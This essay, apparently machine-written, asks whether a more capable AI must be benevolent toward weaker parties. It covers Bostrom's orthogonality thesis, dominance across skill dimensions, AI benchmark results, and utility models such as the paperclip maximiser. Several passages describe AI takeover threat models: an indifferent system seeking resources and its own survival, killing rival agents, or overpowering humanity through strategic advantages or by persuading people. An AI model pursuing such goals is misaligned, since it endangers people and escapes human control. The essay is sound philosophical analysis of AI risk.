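# Whether a More Capable AI Must Be Benevolent Toward the Weaker

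## The question and its terms

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, including social skill and general wisdom. He wrote that such a system could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, but that its designers would still have to specify its motivations. On this view, a machine could know better than any person what is right without wanting to do it.

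People usually assume that wisdom and benevolence come with intelligence, because that is how we picture intelligent humans, according to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions. To ask whether a more capable AI must be benevolent toward the weaker is to ask whether this assumption holds for every mind or only for some of the minds we know.

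The weaker party may be a human being or another AI system. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might be powerful enough to "kill off all other agents", and those agents would include rival machines. He also argued that a superintelligence should share its benefits with all humans and probably with many other sentient creatures. It is unsettled whether an AI system has a good of its own, as a person does, but a stronger system could still block a weaker one's goals or delete it.

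### Capability, dimensions and dominance

A capability is how well a system can do a kind of task when it tries, regardless of its goals. A chess program set to lose to children can still play like a master. Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no stand on whether today's models are agents. They discuss the claim that CICERO, Meta's system for the board game Diplomacy, is able to deceive humans, a claim that could be true of a system that never deceived anyone.

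A dimension of intelligence is a cognitive skill on which we can rank systems, such as planning or reading emotions. Skill at reading emotions is not a sign of sympathy, since a con artist needs it too.

System A dominates system B if A is at least as capable on every dimension and more capable on at least one. The scores below are invented and are out of ten.

| System | Planning | Reading emotions | Mathematics |
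|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 9 |

A dominates B because it scores higher on all three skills. It also dominates C, which it equals on two skills and beats on one. Neither B nor C dominates the other, because C is better at planning and mathematics while B is better at reading emotions. Adding up the scores puts C ahead of B by 22 to 18, but this treats every skill as equally important. If reading emotions counts for three quarters and the other two skills for an eighth each, B comes out ahead of C by about 6.6 to 5.3. Changing the weights cannot put B ahead of A.

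One real system sometimes dominates another. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, dominates its GPT-4, from 2023, on the ten cognitive abilities scored in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025). The paper bases its list on a standard theory of human intelligence and gives each ability up to ten points. GPT-5 scored higher on seven abilities, including mathematics (10 against 4) and on-the-spot reasoning (7 against 0). The two models tied on the other three: storing long-term memories, retrieving them, and speed.

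*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the way Hendrycks and colleagues average the ten scores, because great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. GPT-5, for example, scores zero for storing long-term memories. The objection does not affect the dominance result, which involves no averaging. But that result depends on which abilities are listed. A longer list might include a skill at which GPT-4 is better, and people dispute whether anyone could rank minds on every dimension.

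Dominance also differs from superintelligence. GPT-5 could dominate GPT-4 and still be much worse than people in many fields. A superintelligence only has to be superior in *practically* every field, so humans could still be better in a few.

### Goals, benevolence and moral skill

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it serves some other goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would pursue computers and electricity only as instrumental goals, because they would help it calculate the decimals.

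Benevolence means having the good of another party among one's final goals. A parent who wants a child to be well for the child's sake is benevolent toward the child. A farmer who feeds a calf generously because a fat calf sells for more may have no benevolence toward it. Good treatment is therefore weak evidence of benevolence when the one giving it also benefits.

Benevolence can also vary in scope and strength. A system may be benevolent toward some parties and not others. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom warns that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. A system may also give another party's good much weight or little. One that cared slightly about people and far more about something else would satisfy the definition but might still treat people badly.

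Indifference means giving another party's good no weight, without wishing it harm. A driver, for example, usually has nothing against the insects that hit the windscreen. Malice is another way to lack benevolence, but the standard worry about AI does not require it. The superintelligence in Bostrom's well-known example acts only to make as many paperclips as possible, not out of hatred.

Moral skill is the ability to judge correctly what is right, whether or not one acts on the judgment. For example, a judge who takes a bribe may still know which side deserves to win. Moral skill presupposes that moral questions have correct answers, a condition Bostrom attaches to his own claim. If that condition holds, moral skill is a capability like any other and could be a fourth column in the table above.

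Benevolence cannot be a dimension of capability, because it is a goal. If we counted it as one, a dominant system would have to be at least as benevolent as the system it dominated, which would settle a question about minds by definition.

Researchers who measure AI behaviour draw a similar line, between capabilities and what they call propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour and give the distinction a mathematical form. For a capability, they take the probability of success at a task from a standard model in psychological testing:

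P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity, θ is the strength of the tendency, and each task has a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The factor A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. Success is likely only between the limits. If b₂ grows without limit, no amount is too much, and the second formula reduces to the first. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, with expected winnings of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, so both miss the best option. So it makes sense to call one system better than another on a capability, but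 "more risk-averse" is neither better nor worse until we know the task.

The same researchers found that systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed in predictably different ways. They tested four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. Concern for others was not among them. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since extended the list to 28, including benevolence and altruism. They describe altruism as valuing the gains of other players, biological or artificial, which comes close to benevolence as defined here.

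Romero and colleagues checked test questions meant to measure propensities, including benevolence. One language model wrote the questions, and a second judged, without seeing the intended answer, what range of the propensity each question called for. The second model's range exactly matched the intended one on 30.5% of all questions, but on only 12.8% of those about benevolence. The check did not estimate how benevolent any AI system is.

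The classification also leaves open how benevolence and capability are connected. Height and weight are different quantities, yet tall people tend to be heavier. Benevolence could likewise be distinct from capability by definition and still accompany it in every sufficiently capable mind. People who think intelligence brings goodness usually claim something like this, and they can accept all of the definitions above.

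### Three claims that often run together

Arguments about more capable AI tend to pass quickly over three separate claims:

1. One system can be better than another on every dimension of intelligence.
2. A system that is better on every dimension may lack benevolence toward the weaker one.
3. This lack of benevolence would endanger the weaker one.

One can accept any of these and reject another. Someone who thinks minds are too varied to rank will doubt that one AI could ever dominate a person in every skill. But that person still has reason to worry about an AI that is far ahead in planning, engineering and persuasion and behind only in, say, writing poetry, because an AI needs an advantage only in the skills that matter in a conflict to be dangerous.

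Even if a dominant system were indifferent to the weaker party, it might not be dangerous. It might have no means of acting on the world, or no use for anything the weaker party needs. An argument that it would be dangerous therefore needs a further premise, and Bostrom offers one in *The Superintelligent Will*. The paper's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, concerns only which goals a system might have. To argue that such a system would be a threat, Bostrom adds a second thesis, that agents with very different final goals will often seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

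Benevolence does not guarantee safety. Bostrom's 2003 paper raises the possibility of a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us in advance but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. A system could bring this about while trying to help, if it was mistaken about what is good for people.

### Could lack benevolence, and probably will

The claim that a more capable AI *must* be benevolent means that no such AI could lack benevolence. The claim is false if even one non-benevolent AI of this kind is possible, whether or not anyone ever builds it, so defenders of the claim have to rule out every such case.

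In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues only that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, both as theoretical constructions and as physically possible machines. If he is right, a more capable AI need not be benevolent toward the weaker, but we would still know nothing about how many of these agents people will build. Bostrom similarly qualifies his own thesis in a footnote, noting that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to produce in practice.

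"Could" has stronger and weaker readings. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two of them. The stronger is that nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, and the weaker is that nearly every such pair is compatible in at least one environment. The weaker reading is enough to deny that a more capable AI must be benevolent.

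The fact that a paperclip maximiser is possible does not show how likely one is. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) compares the case with evolution, where a species that worked toward its own extinction is possible but natural selection is unlikely to produce one. Similarly, the kind of AI that developers are likely to produce depends on how they train it, and they have trained their leading models to predict text, which is very different from telling a machine to maximise paperclips. The paper also argues that this kind of training could still produce dangerous goals.

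Some objections to Bostrom are also about likelihood, although they can sound like refutations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic", arguing that intelligence and values develop together in evolved creatures because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. If this is correct and carries over to machines, it would make an indifferent superintelligence less probable. Ruling one out would also require showing that no other route to high intelligence exists.

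Bostrom makes a claim about possibility and a claim about probability in the same paragraph. He first says that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence would have "benevolent concern for others", which requires only that a superintelligence could lack it. He then says that a superintelligence interested only in the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. This bears on probability, but only indirectly, since developers do not choose goals for ease alone and hardly anyone wants a machine devoted to pi. The difference in difficulty matters more if developers aim for a complicated goal, like human welfare, and produce a simpler one by mistake.

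To show that intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, it is enough to show that a more capable AI could lack it. Justifying expensive precautions requires an estimate of how likely that is and how much harm would follow. The probability does not have to exceed one half, since few people would board an aeroplane with a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing. Those who think precautions unnecessary do not have to prove that benevolence is inevitable, only that its absence is very improbable or that a system without it would do little harm.

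The claim also does not specify when a capable AI must become benevolent. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers where an AI's final goal could settle if it changed over time. The possibilities range from almost any goal to only one, the goal that an objectively true morality prescribes. In between, there might be a limited number of goals, and the one a system settled on would depend on where it started. If only some of these goals included concern for the weaker, a capable AI would not have to become benevolent, and the probability of a good outcome would depend heavily on the goals its designers first gave it. If all of them did, the AI would be certain to become benevolent eventually, but a powerful system could still do a great deal of damage before then.

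## Can one mind be better than another on every dimension?

The writer Kevin Kelly denies that any machine will surpass people in everything. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium, he argues that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, each with its own scale, rather than a single quantity. He says we cannot rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence because nobody has a measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, although its mind is weaker in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a "meaningless concept".

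Kelly expects artificial minds to exceed us in many dimensions, but he doubts that any one of them will do everything better. His reason is that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a machine built for many jobs does each of them less well than a machine built for one. He points out that no single machine today can beat an average person at everything that person does physically.

### Ranking minds that have many skills

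The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten leaves open whether machine intelligence has one dimension or many, but he argues that comparison would still be meaningful if it had many. He gives the example of playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league center fielder is vastly better at the position than Felten because they are all better than him at each of these skills.

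Felten is describing dominance, which means being better than another on every dimension. He ranks below a professional center fielder by this standard, but a squirrel does not rank below a person if Kelly is right that squirrels are better at remembering where acorns are.

A reader commenting on Felten's post points out that we know which skills make up center fielding and can measure them, but we have no agreed list of the skills that make up intelligence. Whether one mind is better than another on every dimension depends on what that list includes.

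Kelly's argument from trade-offs is weaker than it looks. A designer with a fixed budget has to give up one thing to get another, but more data and computing power may remove that need. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* and lower on none. An AI system can also use specialised tools, such as a calculator or a chess program. Whether or not these tools count as part of the same mind, anyone competing with the system has to compete with them too.

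Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, think one mind can be smarter than another without being better at every skill. In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine someone who composes music better than his sister but writes worse novels. In that case, they say, neither is clearly smarter, but if she were better at two thousand things and he were better at one, it would be silly to call them equals. On another page, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they agree with critics that intelligence is not a single quantity, but add that humans are still far more intelligent than chimpanzees.

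AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes a similar point with a parody. It quotes a mock paper purporting to prove that no machine could be larger than a human, since height, volume and weight are different measures and people vary on all of them. But a cargo ship is larger than a person on all three, so the comparison doesn't depend on which measure is chosen.

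Comparing one skill with two thousand still depends on how we count skills. Someone could split composing into two thousand smaller skills and treat novel-writing as one.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no correct way to do this counting. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no definitive way to sort them into kinds or decide how much each kind matters. One scoring model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, and an equally plausible model might give a very different number.

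*A Definition of AGI* reports single totals of this kind, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also divides general intelligence into ten faculties, but it proposes describing each system by a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. A profile avoids the problem of weights, though someone still has to choose the ten faculties.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it differs. They expect AI to be strange because it has a different architecture and did not evolve to meet an animal's needs. A strange intelligence may combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make. For example, an image classifier may identify objects correctly under a huge range of conditions and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. People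 have blind spots too, such as being fooled by optical illusions, but nobody takes these as proof that humans are unintelligent.

One absurd mistake does not show that a system lacks great general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ test score does not show that a system has broad ability. In humans the score may go along with other abilities, but we cannot assume that it does in a machine.

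Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human minds and AI systems are built differently. They think an AI that is better than us at some things and worse at others is much more likely than one that beats us at virtually everything. This is reasonable, but a difference in design does not guarantee that each side will be better at something. A mind that is far enough ahead in general may be ahead even at the things it does relatively badly.

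### The chance of winning on every skill

A simple model shows how far ahead one mind would have to be to beat another on every skill. Suppose we score two minds, A and B, on n skills. Each score is drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. Scores on different skills are independent, and A's average is higher than B's by d on every skill. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, d = 3 would be a lead of 45 points.

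On any one skill, A's score minus B's has a mean of d and a variance of 2, because the variances of independent scores add up. A therefore wins with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. Since the skills are independent, we multiply this probability by itself n times:

P(A wins on all n skills) = Φ(d/√2)ⁿ

If d = 0, A has a 50% chance of winning on any given skill and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning on all of ten skills. If d = 3, A has a 98.3% chance of winning on any given skill, but its chance of winning on every skill is about 84% with ten skills and only 18% with a hundred.

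Neither mind changes between these last two cases, only the length of the list. Strict dominance therefore depends on how finely we divide skills, and a critic can often deny it by dividing them further. Merging skills into an average has the opposite effect. It preserves A's lead if A is ahead on every part, and it can put A ahead even when A is behind on one of them.

However, the lead A needs grows slowly with the number of skills. To have an even chance of winning on every skill, A needs a lead of about 2.1 for ten skills, 3.5 for a hundred and 4.5 for a thousand. So a large number of skills makes dominance very unlikely between minds of similar ability, but much less unlikely when one mind is far ahead.

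The assumption of independence also matters. If a mind that is good at one skill tends to be good at others, A's wins tend to come together, so A is more likely to win on every skill. The table gives the chance of this when d = 3 and every pair of skills has the same correlation.

| Correlation between skills | 10 skills | 100 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 68% |
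| 1 | 98% | 98% |

If the correlation between skills is 1, they are effectively one skill, and lengthening the list changes nothing. A critic therefore achieves little by splitting a skill into closely correlated parts. Dividing arithmetic into sums with even numbers and sums with odd numbers adds an item to the list, but it hardly affects whether one mind is better than another on every item, because anyone good at one kind of sum is good at the other.

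Kelly's trade-offs amount to a negative correlation between skills, meaning that a mind that is better at one thing tends to be worse at another. When two minds, A and B, are equal on average and compared on only two skills, A has a 1/4 chance of being better at both if the skills are independent, a 1/3 chance if their correlation is 0.5, and a 1/6 chance if it is −0.5.

The least realistic assumption is probably that A has the same lead on every skill. Suppose instead that A leads by 5 on ninety-nine skills and trails by 2 on one. A is almost certain to win on each of the ninety-nine but has only an 8% chance on the last, so its chance of dominating B is also about 8%. A strange intelligence would have this sort of profile, so it could be far more capable than a person without dominating that person.

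### Where current systems lead and trail

Whether a real system dominates people depends on which people we compare it with. *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's plan for testing AI, proposes giving AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same tasks, then placing each system within the range of human scores for each ability. A system that beat the average adult at every ability would still not dominate most adults, since nearly everyone is above average at something.

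The available results come from separate tests of different systems. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and its researcher Noam Brown claimed that the model surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that it solves extremely hard problems but finds that it has great trouble working out what the user wanted it to do. He describes it as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. This is one reviewer's judgement, although he reports that most feedback from other users was also negative.

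AI models still get some easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, made by a rival company, scored 92.4%. The standard is demanding, since a model that was right 99.9% of the time would have only about a 90% chance of answering the same question a hundred times without a mistake.

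The weaknesses are clearer when a task involves objects. In November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had nine leading models control a simulated humanoid robot, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while separate software kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, and Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano. But none put any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

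These failures may not all be due to the models. In a separate experiment, Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robotic arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software. With improved software and the same model, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

People have also done better than AI models at picturing objects in space. *Humans Outperform Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) in Non-Verbal Tests* (Lesigang and Pietschnig, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3 with 430 people. When judging whether two pictures showed the same object after a rotation, the models mostly ranked between the 0th and 7th percentiles. On puzzles that required completing a pattern of symbols, they ranked from the 0th to the 79th.

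The rotation results look worse than they are because the tests were easy for people. On one test, every participant got at least 18 of 24 items right, so a model that got 17 right would rank below everyone. The researchers also tested the models in February and March 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, Chilson and Schwitzgebel had named everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity as weaknesses of AI systems, and the rotation and robot tests broadly fit those categories.

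Teamwork may be another weakness. The company Skillprint had people and AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, play a cooperative video game in which a virtual rope joined the players. Its *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026) reports that teams of people won 84% of their games and teams of AI systems won 14%. This is a press release promoting the company's own testing platform, and only 25 of the games had all-human teams. The players had to jump and climb in time with one another, so the AI teams may have lost partly because they controlled their characters badly.

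### Emotional understanding

By early 2025, language models had overtaken the average person on written tests of understanding emotions, one of the skills at which many people would expect humans to stay ahead. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. In one question, a man's unpleasant supervisor leaves the company, and the test-taker must choose whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists first tried them out.

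The last column below gives the chance that a typical model scores higher than a randomly chosen person. It is calculated from the published averages and spreads, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Task | Models | People | Chance that the model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what would most help someone in distress | 78% | 52% | over 99% |
| Naming a likely emotion or its cause | 78% | 60% | 90% |
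| Naming mixed emotions | 85% | 67% | 83% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% | 99% |
| Handling another person's emotions at work | 75% | 45% | 94% |

If the five skills were independent, the model would beat a random person on all five about 70% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others (the average correlation between two tests was 0.32). So even with a wide lead on every test, the models would probably lose to a fair number of people on at least one.

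The same questions also tended to be hard for all six models. Agreement among the models was 0.88, while the correlation between their results and people's was 0.46. These are different statistics, but they suggest that AI systems are more like one another than like us. If AI systems tend to share the same weaknesses, it should be easier for one to be better than another AI on every dimension than to be better than a person on every dimension.

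Models have also done well at following what people think about each other's thoughts. A sixth-order task involves six layers of this, in a chain that begins "Anna believes that Ben hopes that Carla knows". *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reports that GPT-4, now an old model, performed at or slightly below adult level overall and better than adults on sixth-order tasks.

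The results of a more recent test are less favorable. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, in English and Chinese. In English, no model correctly identified more than about 38% of hidden emotions. In one case, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature", and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the colleague felt hurt, but the correct answer was restrained dislike.

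Recognising emotions and responding well to them were also separate skills. GPT-5 was the second most accurate of the nine models at recognising emotions in both languages, but when judges compared the models' conversations, it ranked eighth in English and last in Chinese. One user described cooking an anniversary dinner for a husband who came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of solutions.

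The same results show that dominance can disappear when a skill is divided into parts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the Chinese model Qwen3-235B on both overall English scores, one for recognising and reasoning about emotions and one for conversation. Lv and colleagues also break these scores into ten parts. Gemini scored higher on nine but lower on emotion regulation.

An AI's skill in written answers may not carry over to faces and voices. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* tested three Gemini models in early 2025 and found that their performance differed between gestures and voices, and that they were biased toward positive emotions.

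It is also hard to decide what counts as a correct answer. *The rise of super-emotional intelligence* points out that theories of emotion differ even on whether distinct emotions have their own bodily signatures. One of the tests that Schlegel and colleagues used takes its correct answers from a single theory, according to which emotions result from how people appraise their situation. A high score on that test shows that a model's answers fit the theory, but the theory may not be the best account of what people feel.

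### Why danger does not require dominance

Leonard Dung notes in the first footnote of *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an AI might plausibly be able to overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it were superior in some strategically important domains. He cites 2022 work by Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who write about AI risk, but does not develop the argument himself.

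In the dominance calculation, a lead of d = 3 gave A only an 18% chance of beating B on all of a hundred independent skills. If a conflict depended on just five of those skills, A would have a 92% chance of being ahead on all five. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say their argument only requires AI to surpass humans at "skills of immense practical importance". That condition doesn't depend on how many other skills there are or how anyone counts them.

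Our relations with other animals fit this pattern. AGI Friday observes that chimpanzees may be smarter than humans in a few specific ways but survive because humans let them. Similarly, people can't remember where a squirrel buried its acorns, but they can cut down its forest.

A stronger party's weakness can protect the weaker one if it affects something the stronger party needs. A chess program is far better than any person at one kind of strategy but threatens nobody. An AI that cannot reliably pick up a dish would need people, or much better robots, to repair its computers and keep the power on. But it might be able to pay or persuade people to do this work, which would make its clumsiness much less of an obstacle.

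A capable system may also learn to work around its weaknesses. A commenter on the AGI Friday post predicts that even very skilled AI systems will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb to us and really are bad for them, but that they will learn to avoid such situations, much as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. The commenter thinks AI could still threaten human survival, although it would probably look weirder than the usual picture of a machine that smoothly solves every problem.

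## The case that capability leaves goals open

Even if an AI surpassed people in every skill, we would not yet know how it would use those skills. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that a change in one does not force a change in the other. On this view, the most intelligent possible agents include some that want to help people and one that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

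Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Some philosophers think rationality requires more than this. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

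Philosophers also disagree about whether practical rationality is only a matter of taking suitable means to one's ends or includes something more, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains. The thesis can be true either way. If rationality includes something more, an AI that counts sand may be irrational, but it could still predict and plan better than any person.

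### Hume on reason and desire

The thesis goes back to David Hume, who argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. We learn by reasoning what causes what, but this matters to us only if we already care about the cause or the effect. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts with someone only because he wants to pay what he owes. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

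Hume argues that reason can correct a desire in only two ways. It can show that the desire rests on a false belief, as when we stop wanting a fruit on learning that it tastes bad, or it can show that our chosen means will not work. Neither correction applies to someone who has all the facts right and prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, so Hume says that this preference is not contrary to reason.

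He also argues that people think otherwise because some desires are so calm that we hardly feel them, and we mistake them for conclusions of reason. His examples include benevolence and kindness to children. If he is right, a thoughtful person who believes her kindness comes from reason alone is relying on an instinct, and a machine would not acquire that instinct just by reasoning well.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view and think that some beliefs, such as the belief that an act is wrong, can motivate us on their own. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true, for any of three reasons. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override the motivation the belief supplies. A very intelligent agent might never form the beliefs that motivate. Or someone might build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. The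 first reason is enough to answer a mild form of motivational internalism, the view that a moral judgement brings some motivation but not necessarily much.

### Weaker and stronger forms

Armstrong, who defends the thesis, admits that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay efficient for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become efficient. The same goes for an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Armstrong sets aside all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult.

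Bostrom adds that a very unintelligent system might not have the memory for complicated motivations. A thermostat, for example, cannot have human welfare as its goal, because it cannot represent anything so complicated. Greater capability may therefore make benevolence possible. But a more capable system can have a simple goal as easily as a less capable one can, so this exception does not rule out a superintelligence whose goal is to count grains of sand.

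Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Both concern only tractable goals, which an agent could work out how to achieve. This excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more modest claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

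| Form | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | High capability does not guarantee any particular final goal | A goal that every highly capable system must have |
| Weak | For every tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it with great intelligence | A tractable goal that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Strong | Such an agent need not be any more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires | A tractable goal that an agent could have only at some extra cost to its intelligence |

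If the modest form is true, a more capable AI need not be benevolent, but the strong form also matters for competition between systems. If the strong form were false, and an AI could stay indifferent only by failing to understand something about its own goal, benevolent systems might outperform indifferent ones.

Yudkowsky points out that the thesis contradicts the pessimistic claim that every AI will end up caring only about its own survival, as well as the optimistic claim that every AI will come to value all thinking creatures. The thesis implies that a benevolent superintelligence is as possible as an indifferent one.

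### Replacing the goal

One argument for the thesis relies on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible descriptions, and it would be surprising if none described a mind that wanted paperclips. Yudkowsky gives this argument some weight but admits that it would work equally well for any property. The number of possible minds cannot settle the matter alone, since even an infinite set can lack a given property, as the even numbers include no odd ones.

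A better argument shows how to construct the agent. Imagine a simple design with three parts. One part predicts what would happen under each plan, another searches through the plans, and a goal ranks the outcomes. The agent picks the plan π with the highest expected score:

Score of π = Σ P(o | π) · U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, P(o | π) is the predicted probability of that outcome if the agent follows the plan π, U(o) is how highly the outcome ranks under the goal, and Σ means adding up the results for all outcomes. The goal appears only in U. If an engineer replaces U with a different function, the predictions and the search still work as before.

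Suppose that two systems share the same predictions and the same search, and that both find two plans.

| Plan | Paperclips made | Change in human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | +5 |
| B | 900 | −8 |

One system chooses plan A because it ranks outcomes by human welfare, and the other chooses plan B because it ranks them by the number of paperclips. The two systems agree on all the facts. Assuming that morality favours welfare here, both would correctly answer A if someone asked which plan was morally better. The paperclip system does not use that answer when it chooses.

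A goal can also be mixed. Suppose a system scores each plan by its paperclips plus w times the change in welfare, where w is the weight it gives to people. Plan A then scores 100 + 5w and plan B scores 900 − 8w, so the system prefers A only if w is greater than 800/13, or about 62. A system with a weight of 10 has some benevolence by the definition used here, but it still chooses B, which scores 820 to A's 150.

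A small weight on welfare can change a system's choice when avoiding harm means giving up only a few paperclips. Suppose plan C makes 895 paperclips and leaves welfare unchanged. A system with a weight of 1 scores C at 895 and B at 892, so it gives up five paperclips to avoid the harm. A system with a weight of 0 still chooses B. Making either system better at prediction and search would give it more plans to choose from but would not change its weight.

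*Orthogonality*, a page by Yudkowsky and Soares from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates this point with a dialogue between two birds whose species cares deeply about having a prime number of stones in every nest. One bird suggests that a rich alien civilisation would surely spend a tiny fraction of its wealth on correct nests, since it would cost so little. The other replies that the aliens would give correct nests no priority at all, rather than a low one, which means a weight of 0 in the terms of the example. The dialogue shows that low cost alone does not create concern, but it does not show that an AI's weight for human welfare would be exactly 0.

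Yudkowsky supports the construction with a thought experiment in which aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would do research, buy factories and keep ourselves fed. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way. *If Anyone Builds It* has a version with tiny titanium cubes. Someone who must sell cubes to feed a family does not stop because cubes are boring, and neither would a machine whose actions depended only on the number of cubes.

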